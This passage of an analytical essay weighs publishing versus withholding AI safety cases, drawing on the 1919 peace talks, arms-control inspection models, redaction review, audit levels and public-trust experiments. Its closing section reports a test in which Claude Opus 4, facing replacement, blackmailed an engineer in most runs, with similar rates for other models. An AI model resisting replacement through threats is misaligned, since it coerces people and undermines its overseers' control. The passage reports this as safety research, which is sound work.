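The Italian delegation at the Paris Peace Conference had this problem. Italy and the new Yugoslav state both claimed the Adriatic port of Fiume. Lansing reports that Italian leaders received private assurances that Wilson was close to giving way, while a press campaign in Italy raised expectations. In late March 1919 the leaders began to suspect that the assurances were false. By then they could not calm the public, and losing Fiume would almost certainly have brought down their government, so they pressed harder. On 23 April Wilson published a statement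 appealing directly to the Italian people. Prime Minister Vittorio Orlando left for Rome the next day, and Italians turned furiously against Wilson.

Lansing's account supports the case for private talks at least as well as the case against them. He blames secret diplomacy because the private assurances had misled the Italians, but the campaign that trapped them was public, and so was the statement that led Orlando to leave.

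Making it hard to back down can be good for AI safety, though. If a developer publicly promises not to release a model without a particular safeguard, the embarrassment of breaking that promise gives the developer a reason to keep it. Private negotiation would make it easier to trade the safeguard away. Advocates of publication value this pressure as accountability, while advocates of private talks consider it an obstacle to compromise. The pressure may be weaker than either group supposes, since leading developers have already backed away from their public pledges to pause.

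### Agreement without shared reasons

Publishing reasons can also endanger an agreement that was negotiated in private. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), points out that people often agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest principle that supports it, without agreeing on any deeper justification. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had accepted the same list of rights on the condition that nobody asked them why.

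An agreement on AI could work the same way. Imagine that three developers accept a ban on training AI agents without human monitoring, each for a different reason. The first fears losing control of its models, the second fears lawsuits, and the third hopes to slow down a stronger rival. If they had to publish a joint explanation, the first would want to include a warning about loss of control, the second's lawyers might see that warning as an admission of liability, and the third could not state its reason at all.

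Andrew Keane Woods, also a legal scholar, describes the harm of losing this flexibility in *The Transparency Tax* (2018). Transparency takes money and time, but Woods is more concerned about the loss of what he calls "expressive ambiguity", which lets people support the same law while telling themselves, and their followers, different stories about what their support means. An official explanation contradicts some of those stories, and the people who relied on them may withdraw their support. If Woods is right, publishing an agreement's terms does much less harm than publishing the reasons for it, which is an argument for publishing only the terms.

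Sunstein's argument does not justify leaving out reasons altogether. The agreements he has in mind usually include low-level reasons, and he accepts that such agreements can be mistaken or unjust. His argument also works better for disagreements about values than about facts. Suppose one reviewer approves a model because she thinks it knows too little to help with a biological weapon, although she considers its filters useless. Another approves it because he trusts the filters, although he thinks the model knows enough to be dangerous. Both conclude that the release is safe, but if she is right about the filters and he is right about the model's knowledge, it is dangerous.

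Two reviewers may accept an ambiguous safety case for different reasons, and nobody will notice unless someone compares those reasons. Ambiguity is therefore easier to defend in an agreement between developers or governments than in a safety case. Two governments could sign the same limit on training for different reasons, but a developer would still need a complete argument that a particular training run complied with it.

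### Who is left out of closed talks

Critics of private negotiation reply that secrecy also protects people who serve the wrong interests. A captured regulator, like the biased official in the example, has come to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The bargaining models also start with a fixed set of negotiators, so they cannot show what happens to people excluded from the negotiation.

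The closed talks at the Paris Peace Conference affected the smaller Allied countries, but their delegates saw only a summary of the treaty, on the day before the Germans received the full text. Lansing thinks few of them objected openly because they feared objecting would get them worse terms. A lack of complaints about closed talks is therefore weak evidence that the people affected accept them.

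China suffered more directly. China and Japan both claimed Germany's former rights in the Chinese province of Shantung. According to Lansing, the leaders awarded the rights to Japan in a confidential deal. In return, Japan dropped its threat not to sign the treaty and its demand for a declaration of racial equality, and promised orally to return some sovereignty over the territory to China. The published treaty included the award, but Japan never confirmed its promise in writing or in a formal public declaration. Publishing a result does not necessarily reveal what the parties exchanged for it.

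Lansing believed that Japan could not have won on these grounds before an impartial commission, because they had nothing to do with who had the better claim. He was speculating, and he disliked the whole settlement. But some bargains do depend on nobody having to defend them, and Kant's publicity test is meant to detect roughly this kind of bargain. A government might, for example, approve a risky model in exchange for the developer's support on an unrelated policy. The public would see the approval and might assume it was based on the safety evidence.

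AI safety is only partly a matter for experts, which limits how far defenders of closed talks can appeal to expertise. Reinsch, a former American minister to China, considered a similar argument about diplomacy. He thought people reasonably trust engineers because engineers can demonstrate that their methods work, whereas foreign policy means choosing between alternatives whose results nobody can calculate. AI safety involves both kinds of judgment. Experts are best placed to say whether a test measured what a model can do, but they have no special authority over how many deaths count as a severe risk or how much risk strangers should bear for a useful product.

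Reinsch accepted some confidential discussion. He thought that secrecy about negotiating methods did less harm than secrecy about aims or agreements, and he doubted that even Lincoln could have managed without some private communication. His examples also suggest that a promise to publish the result needs to be enforced. The League of Nations required its members to publish their treaties, but some of the most powerful did not comply.

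Reinsch was also disappointed by the Washington Conference of 1921, which the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened with public proposals. The proposals were very popular, but the delegates returned to private bargaining once they reached the details. But the conference did produce a treaty limiting battleships, so this combination worked better than Reinsch's disappointment suggests.

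Closed talks may also leak. Reinsch says most of what happened at Paris got out, but so mixed with rumour that the public gave up trying to separate the two. Secrecy can also make negotiators distrust each other. Education Next's *Let the Public In*, an opinion piece on bargaining between American school boards and teachers' unions, mentions that Salem, Oregon, tried open negotiations after each side accused the other of bad faith the year before.

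Negotiators could include the people affected by giving them a seat, without opening the talks to the public. The smaller countries at Paris could have read and debated the treaty without the press in the room. In talks about AI, the extra seats might go to biosecurity experts, or to governments that have no large developers but whose citizens would bear the risk. Capture would still be possible, because a developer can court these representatives as easily as it can court a regulator, and the people they represent could not see it happening.

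## The case for publishing with limited, independently checked redactions

A developer could keep its staff debates and negotiations private and still publish its reasons and most of its evidence. Supporters of this third view would let the developer redact dangerous or commercially valuable details, provided that an independent reader reports publicly on the redactions.

### Publishing the reasons but not the meeting

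The distinction between transparency of rationale (the reasons and evidence) and transparency of process (the deliberation itself) comes from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who includes a description of the procedure in the rationale. According to the news site IVN (2014), she acknowledges that advocates of democracy have traditionally pushed for more transparency, but she wants them to ask where it is most valuable and where it is likely to do harm.

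Transparency of rationale is more demanding than Wilson's open covenants, since governments can publish a treaty without giving any reason for signing it. A developer that publishes its rationale has to give reasons that outsiders can compare with the facts.

The political theorist Simone Chambers studied how meeting in private affects the quality of the reasons people give. In private, people can admit doubts, follow a complicated point and drop an argument that has failed, but they may also settle for reasons that only the people present would accept. In front of a large audience, they have to appeal to everyone's interests, but they may do so shallowly, by flattering the listeners or playing on their fears.

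In a private meeting, a company's safety committee might be persuaded by a reason the company would hesitate to print, such as "Another month of tests would lose us our lead." If the committee met in front of the press, its members might be afraid to say that a test was badly designed. If it meets in private but must publish its rationale, members can speak freely but still have to find a reason that outsiders could accept. However, the committee may decide for the commercial reason and publish a different one. A reviewer who can read the minutes might notice this, but someone who reads only the published rationale almost certainly wouldn't.

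### Secrets kept under a public rule

A published rationale has to include facts, and some facts in a safety case are dangerous to print. Governments have the same problem. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who observed that citizens cannot evaluate some policies because evaluating them would defeat them. Thompson proposed that a government may keep a secret if citizens and their representatives can openly debate whether it should keep secrets of that kind. For example, people can decide whether the police may use unmarked cars without learning which cars are unmarked.

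The rule for withholding information can be public even when the information's existence is secret. American authorities sometimes refuse to confirm that a document exists, because doing so would reveal what they are trying to protect. Lawyers call this a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers even this compatible with publicity if people can debate the permitted grounds for refusal and there are procedures to check how officials use them. A developer might similarly announce that it will not name the pathogens in its tests, because a list would show which ones it considers most dangerous.

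People can know the rule for keeping information secret without knowing whether a particular secret supports the claim based on it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Americans knew that their government classified intelligence, and broadly why. The government argued, partly from classified information, that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction and was associated with the terrorists who had attacked the United States. As Chinen recounts, neither claim was true. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the intelligence agencies' conclusion in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. An independent reader could have told the public, without naming any sources, that the withheld material contained little direct evidence.

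Chinen also suggests how such a reader might test a claim that secrecy is needed. He thinks protecting intelligence sources and methods is sometimes a compelling reason for secrecy but often a weak one. Outsiders may already know about a method, or may be unable to counter it even if they do. A source is only as valuable as its information, which may have had little influence on the decision. A safety case reviewer could ask whether a detail is already public, whether an attacker could use it, and how much protection would be lost by publishing it. Chinen would heavily discount the argument for secrecy when its defenders cannot answer questions like these.

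### When inspection exposes too much

When rivals verify an agreement, the details that prove compliance may also help the other side. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman use this problem to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money. A state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections, but an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

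In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring can miss a violation but never reports a false one. An agreement with inspections has to meet two requirements. Inspection must detect cheating often enough that cheating does not pay, and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Call the least inspection that provides enough assurance *a*, and the most that is still safe for the inspected state *s*. An agreement is possible only if:

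*a* ≤ *s*

In the model, if inspectors learned nothing useful except whether the other side was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The two sides could increase inspections until they were sufficient.

The following invented example shows how the condition can fail. Two rival developers consider agreeing not to train models above a certain size without specific safeguards. Let *p* be the chance that an inspection catches a violation. A developer gains 6 points from a violation that nobody detects and loses 4 from one that the inspectors catch, so its expected gain from cheating is:

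6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p*

Cheating no longer brings a gain on average once *p* reaches 0.6, so the rival needs inspection of at least 0.6. But the inspectors also see valuable training methods. Suppose the inspected developer loses 20*p* points from this exposure and gains 10 points from the agreement. It will then accept inspection of at most 0.5, where cheating still gains a point on average. At 0.6 it would lose 12 points from the exposure, more than it gains from the agreement, so no agreement is possible.

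If an intermediary carries out the inspections and tells the rival only whether it found a violation, some secrets may still leak, but the expected loss from exposure falls to about 14*p*. The inspected developer will then accept an inspection level of up to about 0.7, so any level between 0.6 and 0.7 satisfies both sides.

One developer must be able to trust the intermediary's discretion, and its rival must be able to rely on the intermediary's reports. If the intermediary overlooks or suppresses one in five of the violations that its inspections uncover, then even when inspections have a 0.7 chance of uncovering a violation, the rival's chance of hearing about it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the agreement fails again. For the agreement to hold, the intermediary has to report at least six of every seven violations it uncovers.

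Iraq shows that an international inspectorate does not automatically have this trust. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched the country for banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

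The severity of the trade-off depends on what other secrets inspectors can see at the same site, which Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets. Inspectors can check that a country is not producing fissile material by visiting a few large plants, but to check that it is not building that material into weapons, they might have to visit many military bases, where they would learn much more. Evidence about AI safety is probably closer to the second case, because the records that show whether a training run had the promised safeguards may also show how the developer trains its models.

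Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in Iraq, in the great powers' arms talks between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Between the wars, the most successful limits covered only large warships, which each side could count by espionage without sending inspectors. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. They also chose their cases for variety, so the cases cannot establish how often the trade-off prevents an agreement.

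Keeping secrets can also help an international body learn about violations. A government that catches another one cheating may stay silent because publishing the proof would reveal how it found out. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, after the agency became better at protecting it, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Growing concern about nuclear weapons might explain part of the increase in sharing. Carnegie and Carson also recognise a drawback, that governments with good intelligence gain quiet influence over the agency.

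Their finding matters for a joint body of AI developers. A company might report a rival it suspected of breaking a shared limit, or a weakness it found in a safeguard that all the developers used, only if the body could keep the details confidential. If every report automatically became public, the body might receive fewer of them, and the public could learn less.

### A public policy on redactions

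Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes a way to check redactions in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He would rather developers published risk reports than safety cases, because he thinks having to argue for safety biases the writers, but his method would work for either kind of document.

The developer would first publish a redaction policy allowing it to remove important intellectual property that has little bearing on risk, and possibly information that would be very dangerous to release. Embarrassing results would stay in. The policy meets Thompson's condition, and it is narrower than a promise to withhold "sensitive" material because a reader can point to a redaction that violates it.

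The developer would also have to flag any redaction that hides something important for understanding the risk. Suppose a report lists the steps in making a pathogen that novices completed with the model's help, and the developer removes both the names of the steps and how many were completed. The names might help an attacker, but the number probably would not, and readers need it to tell whether the result was reassuring. A flag would at least show them that the missing number matters.

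Publicly named reviewers with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest would then read the full report. They would check whether the redactions followed the policy, and say whether each was reasonable and whether the redactions removed key evidence of risk. A redaction can follow the policy and still mislead readers. In the pathogen example, the policy might allow the developer to remove the names of the steps, but the novices might have failed only at the easy ones. A reviewer could warn readers that the hidden names make the result look better than it is.

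The reviewers could ask for more information and use the redacted passages to comment on the overall risk. The developer could reply before publication. Ideally, Greenblatt would go further and have independent people inside the company write the report, with as much access as employees have.

He also suggests admitting several groups with different views. A group might qualify by paying a large deposit, collecting signatures or getting a government to appoint it. It would need good security, and its members might have to promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. These rules would make it harder for a developer to choose only friendly reviewers.

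Greenblatt has doubts about parts of this. He does not think it obvious that outsiders would do much better than employees where a developer has a strong safety team, though the public can more easily criticise a company for refusing a named reviewer than for how it staffs an internal team. Embedding outsiders might also discourage staff from sharing damaging findings internally, if they expect those findings to reach the report. Because the full procedure is expensive, he is open to a company piloting it while keeping control of the results, then committing to it once its models reach a specified level of ability.

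### How much a reviewer can vouch for

Greenblatt's reviewers mainly judge whether the information they receive would be sufficient if true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how an auditor could find out whether such information is true. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", and auditors get deeper confidential access at each higher level.

| Level | Length and access | Problems it can detect | Problems it can miss |
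|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, a few internal documents, some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | At least several months; deeper access to models, full safety documents, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence, selective use of favourable test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
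| 3, high | Several years; complete access to all models and the authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves compromised monitoring systems or collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate audit teams, short-notice inspections, checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

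The levels describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The same favourable finding is stronger evidence at higher levels. At level 1, "we found no evidence that the model helps with new cyberattacks" means that the auditor looked for a few weeks and mostly believed what the company said. At level 3, the auditor would have checked every important part of the safety case directly.

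Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought the higher levels might be ready in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon, but they were unsure. They very roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit about $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year.

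The highest level is meant for cases like the one Coe and Vaynman describe. Brundage and colleagues think it might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. But it requires the most intrusive access, so it would make the trade-off worse unless auditors can stop what they learn from reaching a rival.

Companies discussing a merger use "clean teams", whose members may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could check redactions at the developer's offices on devices the company monitors, or split the work so that no auditor sees everything. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps both the model and the tester's questions confidential, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A government that expects espionage might reject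 all of these precautions.

Under this proposal, the public would see less of the underlying material than under Greenblatt's. The company's board and relevant executives would receive the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases. The company could publish a summary, and the auditor would attest that it was fair. Arbitrators, or eventually a standards body, would settle disputes over redactions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do. This would give companies a reason not to classify everything as secret.

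### Whether the public only exchanges one kind of trust for another

Most people cannot read the redacted passages under either proposal, so critics can say that the public has merely swapped trust in the developer for trust in the reviewer. Rahul Sagar raises a similar problem about governments in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Elections can keep officials in check only if voters have the information to judge them, and secrecy takes that information away.

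At level 1, the lowest level of assurance, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements. The public still has to trust the developer to tell the truth, and now also has to trust the auditor to report it accurately. The auditor's approval could do harm if readers mistook it for proof that the company had hidden nothing. Higher levels do replace trust in the developer, but they give a great deal of responsibility to people whose work few others can see.

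Greenblatt's proposal has the opposite weakness, because reviewers who assume the information is true will not catch a developer that falsifies it. But the public can check more for itself, including what the policy allows, where the flagged gaps are, who the reviewers are and whether they disagree. A reader who sees forty flagged redactions in the chapter on biological weapons and none elsewhere learns where information was withheld without having to trust anyone's judgment of the model. The two proposals would work better together, with auditors testing whether the evidence is genuine and reviewers publicly explaining what the redactions hide.

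Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a misleading redaction. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if a shared blind spot accounts for 20 of those 30 percentage points, all three will miss it about 20% of the time. Few people have the expertise for this work, and many of them hold shares in AI companies or once worked for one, so shared blind spots are likely. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a doctoral dissertation, argues that mandatory disclosure is rarely enough and proposes adversarial practices for challenging secrecy that officials cannot justify. For AI, that approach would favour including at least one reviewer whom the developer would not have chosen.

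A reviewer who depends on a developer for fees or future access has a reason to be lenient, even if the contract does not tie payment to the result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the companies they audit. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company and, at level 3 and above, require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

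They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the United States created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. This body could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether that auditor reached the same conclusion, and it could withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work. The public would need to trust this body as well, but a bad auditor would face a real risk of exposure.

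If the redactions expired, ordinary readers could eventually check some of the reviewers' work. Freedom-of-information systems already postpone some disclosures instead of refusing them permanently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years. If the developer then had to restore the redacted passage, readers could compare it with what the reviewer had said about it, and a reviewer who expected this would have a reason to be careful. Instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon would have to stay secret for much longer, so the public would still depend on the reviewer's word for the most dangerous evidence.

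## Does disclosure make safety decisions more acceptable to the public?

Experiments on government decisions suggest people are often more willing to accept a decision when they learn the reasons for it. But the effect is unreliable and can reverse when a decision trades lives against money, as many safety decisions do. These experiments measure only whether people accept a decision, so they can't establish whether it deserves acceptance.

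In *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?* (2014), the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht lists four ways transparency might increase acceptance. It might lead to better decisions, which people come to trust. It might also seem fairer than secrecy, help people understand the decision, or make them feel they can hold someone accountable for it. Experiments mostly test the last three, because the researchers write the decision in advance and keep it the same for everyone. If publishing a safety case led a developer to correct a mistake, and people trusted the developer more a few years later as a result, these experiments would not detect the increase in trust.

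### Explaining a decision or opening the meeting

In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) asked people to read short invented accounts of a school adopting new rules of conduct. Some accounts gave the reasons for the rules, and others also let readers follow the deliberation. Readers who learned the reasons were more willing to accept how the school had made the decision. Letting readers follow the deliberation raised acceptance more than a careful explanation afterwards only if the participants argued respectfully and rationally.

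This supports Mansbridge's preference for transparency of rationale. A developer might gain most of the available acceptance by explaining a release decision well, without publishing the minutes of its internal meetings. But school rules are very different from catastrophic risk, and other experiments have found that describing the procedure helps. In 2018, for example, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen found that it increased trust in a local government.

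A later experiment looked at regulators, whose work is closer to AI safety. *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019) surveyed a representative sample of 1,546 Dutch adults about the agencies that supervise schools, healthcare and financial markets. In the scenario, an agency had to decide whether to punish an organisation or show leniency. One group read only general information about the agency. The others also read about the decision, either alone or with an explanation of how the agency made it, why, or both.

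Information about the decision increased trust in the education and health inspectorates but not in the financial regulator. Giving the reasons increased trust noticeably more than other kinds of information did, but only for the education inspectorate. The researchers had expected reasons to help more generally, because people who dislike a decision look for flaws in it and a good explanation might answer their objections. The study divided its sample into 15 groups of about 100 people, so it could easily have missed small effects.

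An AI company also differs from a school or an inspectorate because it makes money from the release it is justifying. Readers might discount its reasons because of that alone, even if they are good.

### Decisions that put lives at risk

De Fine Licht (2014) argued in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that transparency works less well when a decision involves life and death. The Business of Government (2014), a blog on public management, describes her experiment with 1,032 participants. In one scenario, officials closed a library to fund a non-profit organisation. In the other, they built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. Participants read about a decision that officials made in secret, explained afterwards or opened to the public from the start. They then said how fair it was and whether they would accept it or protest.

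When the process was fully open, participants accepted the library closure even if they disagreed with it, but they were more willing to protest against the traffic decision. They were less likely to protest against it if officials only explained it afterwards. De Fine Licht argues that this is because some trade-offs are taboo. Every road budget implies a comparison between the price of a barrier and the risk to pedestrians, but people may be angry to see officials make it.

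A safety case can make this kind of comparison explicit. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a yearly limit of one in ten million. For an event that killed exactly 1,000 people, that would mean an average of one death every 10,000 years (1,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.0001 deaths a year). The limit is tiny, but a company that publishes it has told the public what chance of killing a thousand people it would accept to sell a product. Some readers will find that outrageous. If the traffic result applies to AI, a company could win more acceptance with a vague statement that it found no meaningful risk than with a precise limit, even though the limit gives critics much more to check.

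It is less clear whether openness about such decisions is ever worse than secrecy. According to The Business of Government, de Fine Licht considers either form of transparency better than none. But in her dissertation, which covers five experiments, she concludes that transparency can reduce acceptance when lives are at stake. One of the experiments concerned healthcare priorities, where the trade-off is even harder to ignore than in a traffic budget.

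### Looking less competent

Openness can also make an organisation look worse at its job. In *The effect of transparency in trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments with a total of 381 students in the Netherlands and repeated them with 279 in South Korea. The Dutch students answered questions about their local government's policy on air pollution, and the Koreans about their national government's policy on identity theft. In each experiment, some students read a website about the policy and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty from 1 to 5.

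The table shows the average competence rating without and with the information. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What students read | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A full account of how the government decided | 3.38 → 3.28 | 2.66 → 1.73* |
| The policy's good and bad sides | 3.22 → 3.02 | 2.37 → 1.97* |
| Good results | 3.15 → 3.23 | 2.93 → 3.23 |
| Bad results | 3.15 → 3.07 | 2.93 → 1.87* |

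The Korean students' opinion of their government's competence fell sharply after they read how it had made the decision, almost as much as it did after they read about bad results. The Dutch students' opinion hardly changed. Openness did not make the government seem significantly more honest in either country, which is surprising because openness seems more likely to demonstrate honesty than any other quality.

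Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that Koreans accept greater inequality of power and feel more dependent on their government, so evidence that it is fallible disturbs them more. The Dutch may also be more used to reading criticism of their government. However, the two countries' students read about different problems and different levels of government, so culture may not explain the gap at all. South Korea had recorded over a million identity thefts in a decade, and a website about the government's response may have reminded the Korean students of its failures.

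The samples are also small. The Korean experiment on bad results, for instance, compared 17 students with a control group of 19. The three Korean control groups had read nothing, yet their average competence ratings ranged from 2.37 to 2.93. That 0.56 difference is larger than the 0.40 drop after students read about the policy's good and bad sides, so that drop deserves little weight. The drops of 0.93 and 1.06 are harder to dismiss because both exceed 0.56.

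A fall in trust can be justified. If a system card shows that a developer's tests missed a serious problem, readers are probably right to think less of the developer's competence. A company that wants approval will still see the loss of trust as a disadvantage of publishing.

### Seeming open

People's acceptance of a decision can depend more on what they hear about it than on what they read themselves. In an experiment with 1,099 participants (De Fine Licht, *Transparency actually*, 2014), those who thought a political decision was transparent also considered it fairer and were more willing to accept it. But their impression of transparency depended mostly on cues, such as an outside source's statement about how open the process had been. The actual degree of transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. Existing attitudes may also explain part of the link between perceived transparency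 and acceptance, because people who already trust a government may assume it is open.

If AI companies face a similar public, a well-known evaluator's remark that a company had been "very open" could do more to win acceptance than 200 pages of evidence. The remark would help the company just as much if the evaluator had seen very little. Acceptance by officials doesn't prove quality either, since an inquiry condemned the Nimrod aircraft's safety case after British officials had accepted it.

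How information gets out can also matter. In a master's thesis at Central European University, Mackeviciute (2019) found that people did not view a city council's decision more favourably when they knew the council had released information about it voluntarily. But when they knew the information had leaked, they thought the procedure less fair, the council less trustworthy and the decision less legitimate. This suggests that a developer that publishes an embarrassing test result will gain little public approval but may avoid the larger loss of approval a leak would cause, though it still has to guess how likely a leak is.

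### Trust in AI companies

None of these experiments showed people a safety case from an AI company. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested a different kind of AI disclosure, telling readers of a news article that AI helped to write it. The 40 participants read articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure reduced their trust and willingness to subscribe. Both disclosures made readers more likely to check the article's sources, and the detailed one had the larger effect.

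The sample was tiny, and using AI to write an article is not a catastrophic risk. But readers responded as O'Neill thought they should, by checking claims before trusting them. A publisher who looked only at subscriptions would conclude that the detailed disclosure had failed.

AI companies would be publishing to an audience that already doubts them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This doubt could make disclosure more effective, because companies have more trust to gain, or less effective, because sceptical readers will look for the worst passage.

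A survey's wording also affects what counts as a gain. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in the AI industry by averaging three answers on a scale from 1 to 7. One question asks how far people trust AI companies. The others ask whether developers put safety above profits and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions, with "no" scored as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7.

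Suppose a reader first answers "yes" to the question about control. She then reads a safety case in which the developer admits it cannot predict how its next model will behave, and she changes her answer to "not sure". Her trust score falls by one point (3 ÷ 3), although her new answer is better informed and the developer has been honest with her. A falling trust score could therefore mean that disclosure worked as its advocates intended.

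### Reactor designs in Britain

Nuclear regulators have much more experience of publishing redacted safety arguments. In Britain, a company can submit a new reactor design for a Generic Design Assessment before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines safety and security, and the Environment Agency examines the effects on people and the environment.

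The company puts its safety case on a public website, after removing commercially confidential information and details that could help someone attack a plant. Anyone can send a question or comment through the website. The company has to reply, and the regulators see the exchange. The regulators read the full case and publish their own assessments. The Environment Agency also consults the public on its preliminary conclusions before making a final decision. In early 2021, for example, it consulted on the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design that its backers hoped to build at Bradwell in Essex. Both regulators approved the design in February 2022.

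This arrangement resembles publication with checked redactions, except that the independent reader is a public authority that can say no. An AI developer that copied only the website and the comment form would leave out that authority, which is the most important part.

The process does not show how many people accept the reactor. People who comment on a long technical document are self-selected, and many are engineers, campaigners or people who live near a proposed site. Few comments could mean that the public is satisfied, uninterested or unable to follow the document. In experiments on regulatory consultations, people accepted the procedure more readily when the regulator heard from both industry and consumers, but consultation did not directly make them accept the outcome. Similarly, an opponent of nuclear power could think the assessment was fair and still oppose the reactor.

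### A nuclear waste repository in Sweden

Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel had a published safety case and strong local support, but the support had other causes. SKB, a company owned by the nuclear industry, plans to bury the fuel in copper canisters about 500 metres underground at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. In 2011 it applied for permission and published SR-Site, an assessment of whether the repository would stay safe for up to a million years. SKB's own polls have regularly found that about four in five residents support the repository. The municipal council voted in favour in 2020, and the government approved the project in January 2022.

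Local support was already high before SKB published SR-Site, so the document cannot have created it. Östhammar has had a nuclear power station since 1980, and many residents work there or know someone who does. The municipality could veto the repository, and it received money from a national fund, financed by the nuclear companies, to examine the plans and hire its own experts. SKB and its owners also agreed to invest up to two billion kronor in Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the other municipality on the final shortlist.

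Familiarity with nuclear power probably mattered a great deal. In the 1990s SKB studied two northern municipalities without nuclear plants, Storuman and Malå, and voters in both rejected further investigation in local referendums. Those votes took place long before SR-Site existed, so they provide little evidence about the effect of publication, but they show that some communities refuse when they can. People who live with the risks of an advanced AI model have no similar veto, and most have no local jobs to gain from it.

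The Swedish case also shows that the public can accept a project before it is clear that its safety case deserves trust. In January 2018, while polls in Östhammar remained favourable, an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository unless SKB produced further evidence that the copper canisters would last. Researchers outside the company had argued for years that copper could corrode faster than SKB assumed. The radiation safety regulator, which had reviewed the same application, recommended approval. SKB submitted more evidence on corrosion in 2019, and the government eventually approved the repository.

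Four out of five residents had accepted the project when the court still considered an important part of the safety argument incomplete. Their support may have been reasonable, since they could rely on their own experts and their veto, but it was not evidence about the copper. Publishing the case helped outside scientists and the court test it, whether or not it changed public opinion.

### The blackmail test in Claude Opus 4's system card

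Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the emails described the new model as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement in 84% of runs.

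Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model almost no choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. It explained this in the card, and added that the model preferred ethical methods, such as pleading with decision-makers, when it had more options. But news reports around the world ran the headline "AI resorts to blackmail". Some commentators defended Anthropic and feared that the coverage would lead developers to stop running such tests or to withhold the results.

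The first company to report that its model chose blackmail in a test looks worse than companies that have not run the test. In June 2025 Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The document behind the May headlines was honest, but readers who concluded from them that Claude was unusually dangerous were mistaken, because they had no results for other models to compare with Claude's.

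*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies disclose AI risks, describes a similar problem across the wider economy. Most of the companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, so outsiders cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that does not manage them at all. According to the study, companies that do disclose get little credit and may attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. If every developer had to report the results of the same tests, developers would be penalized less for honestly reporting bad results, and readers could see which models did worse.

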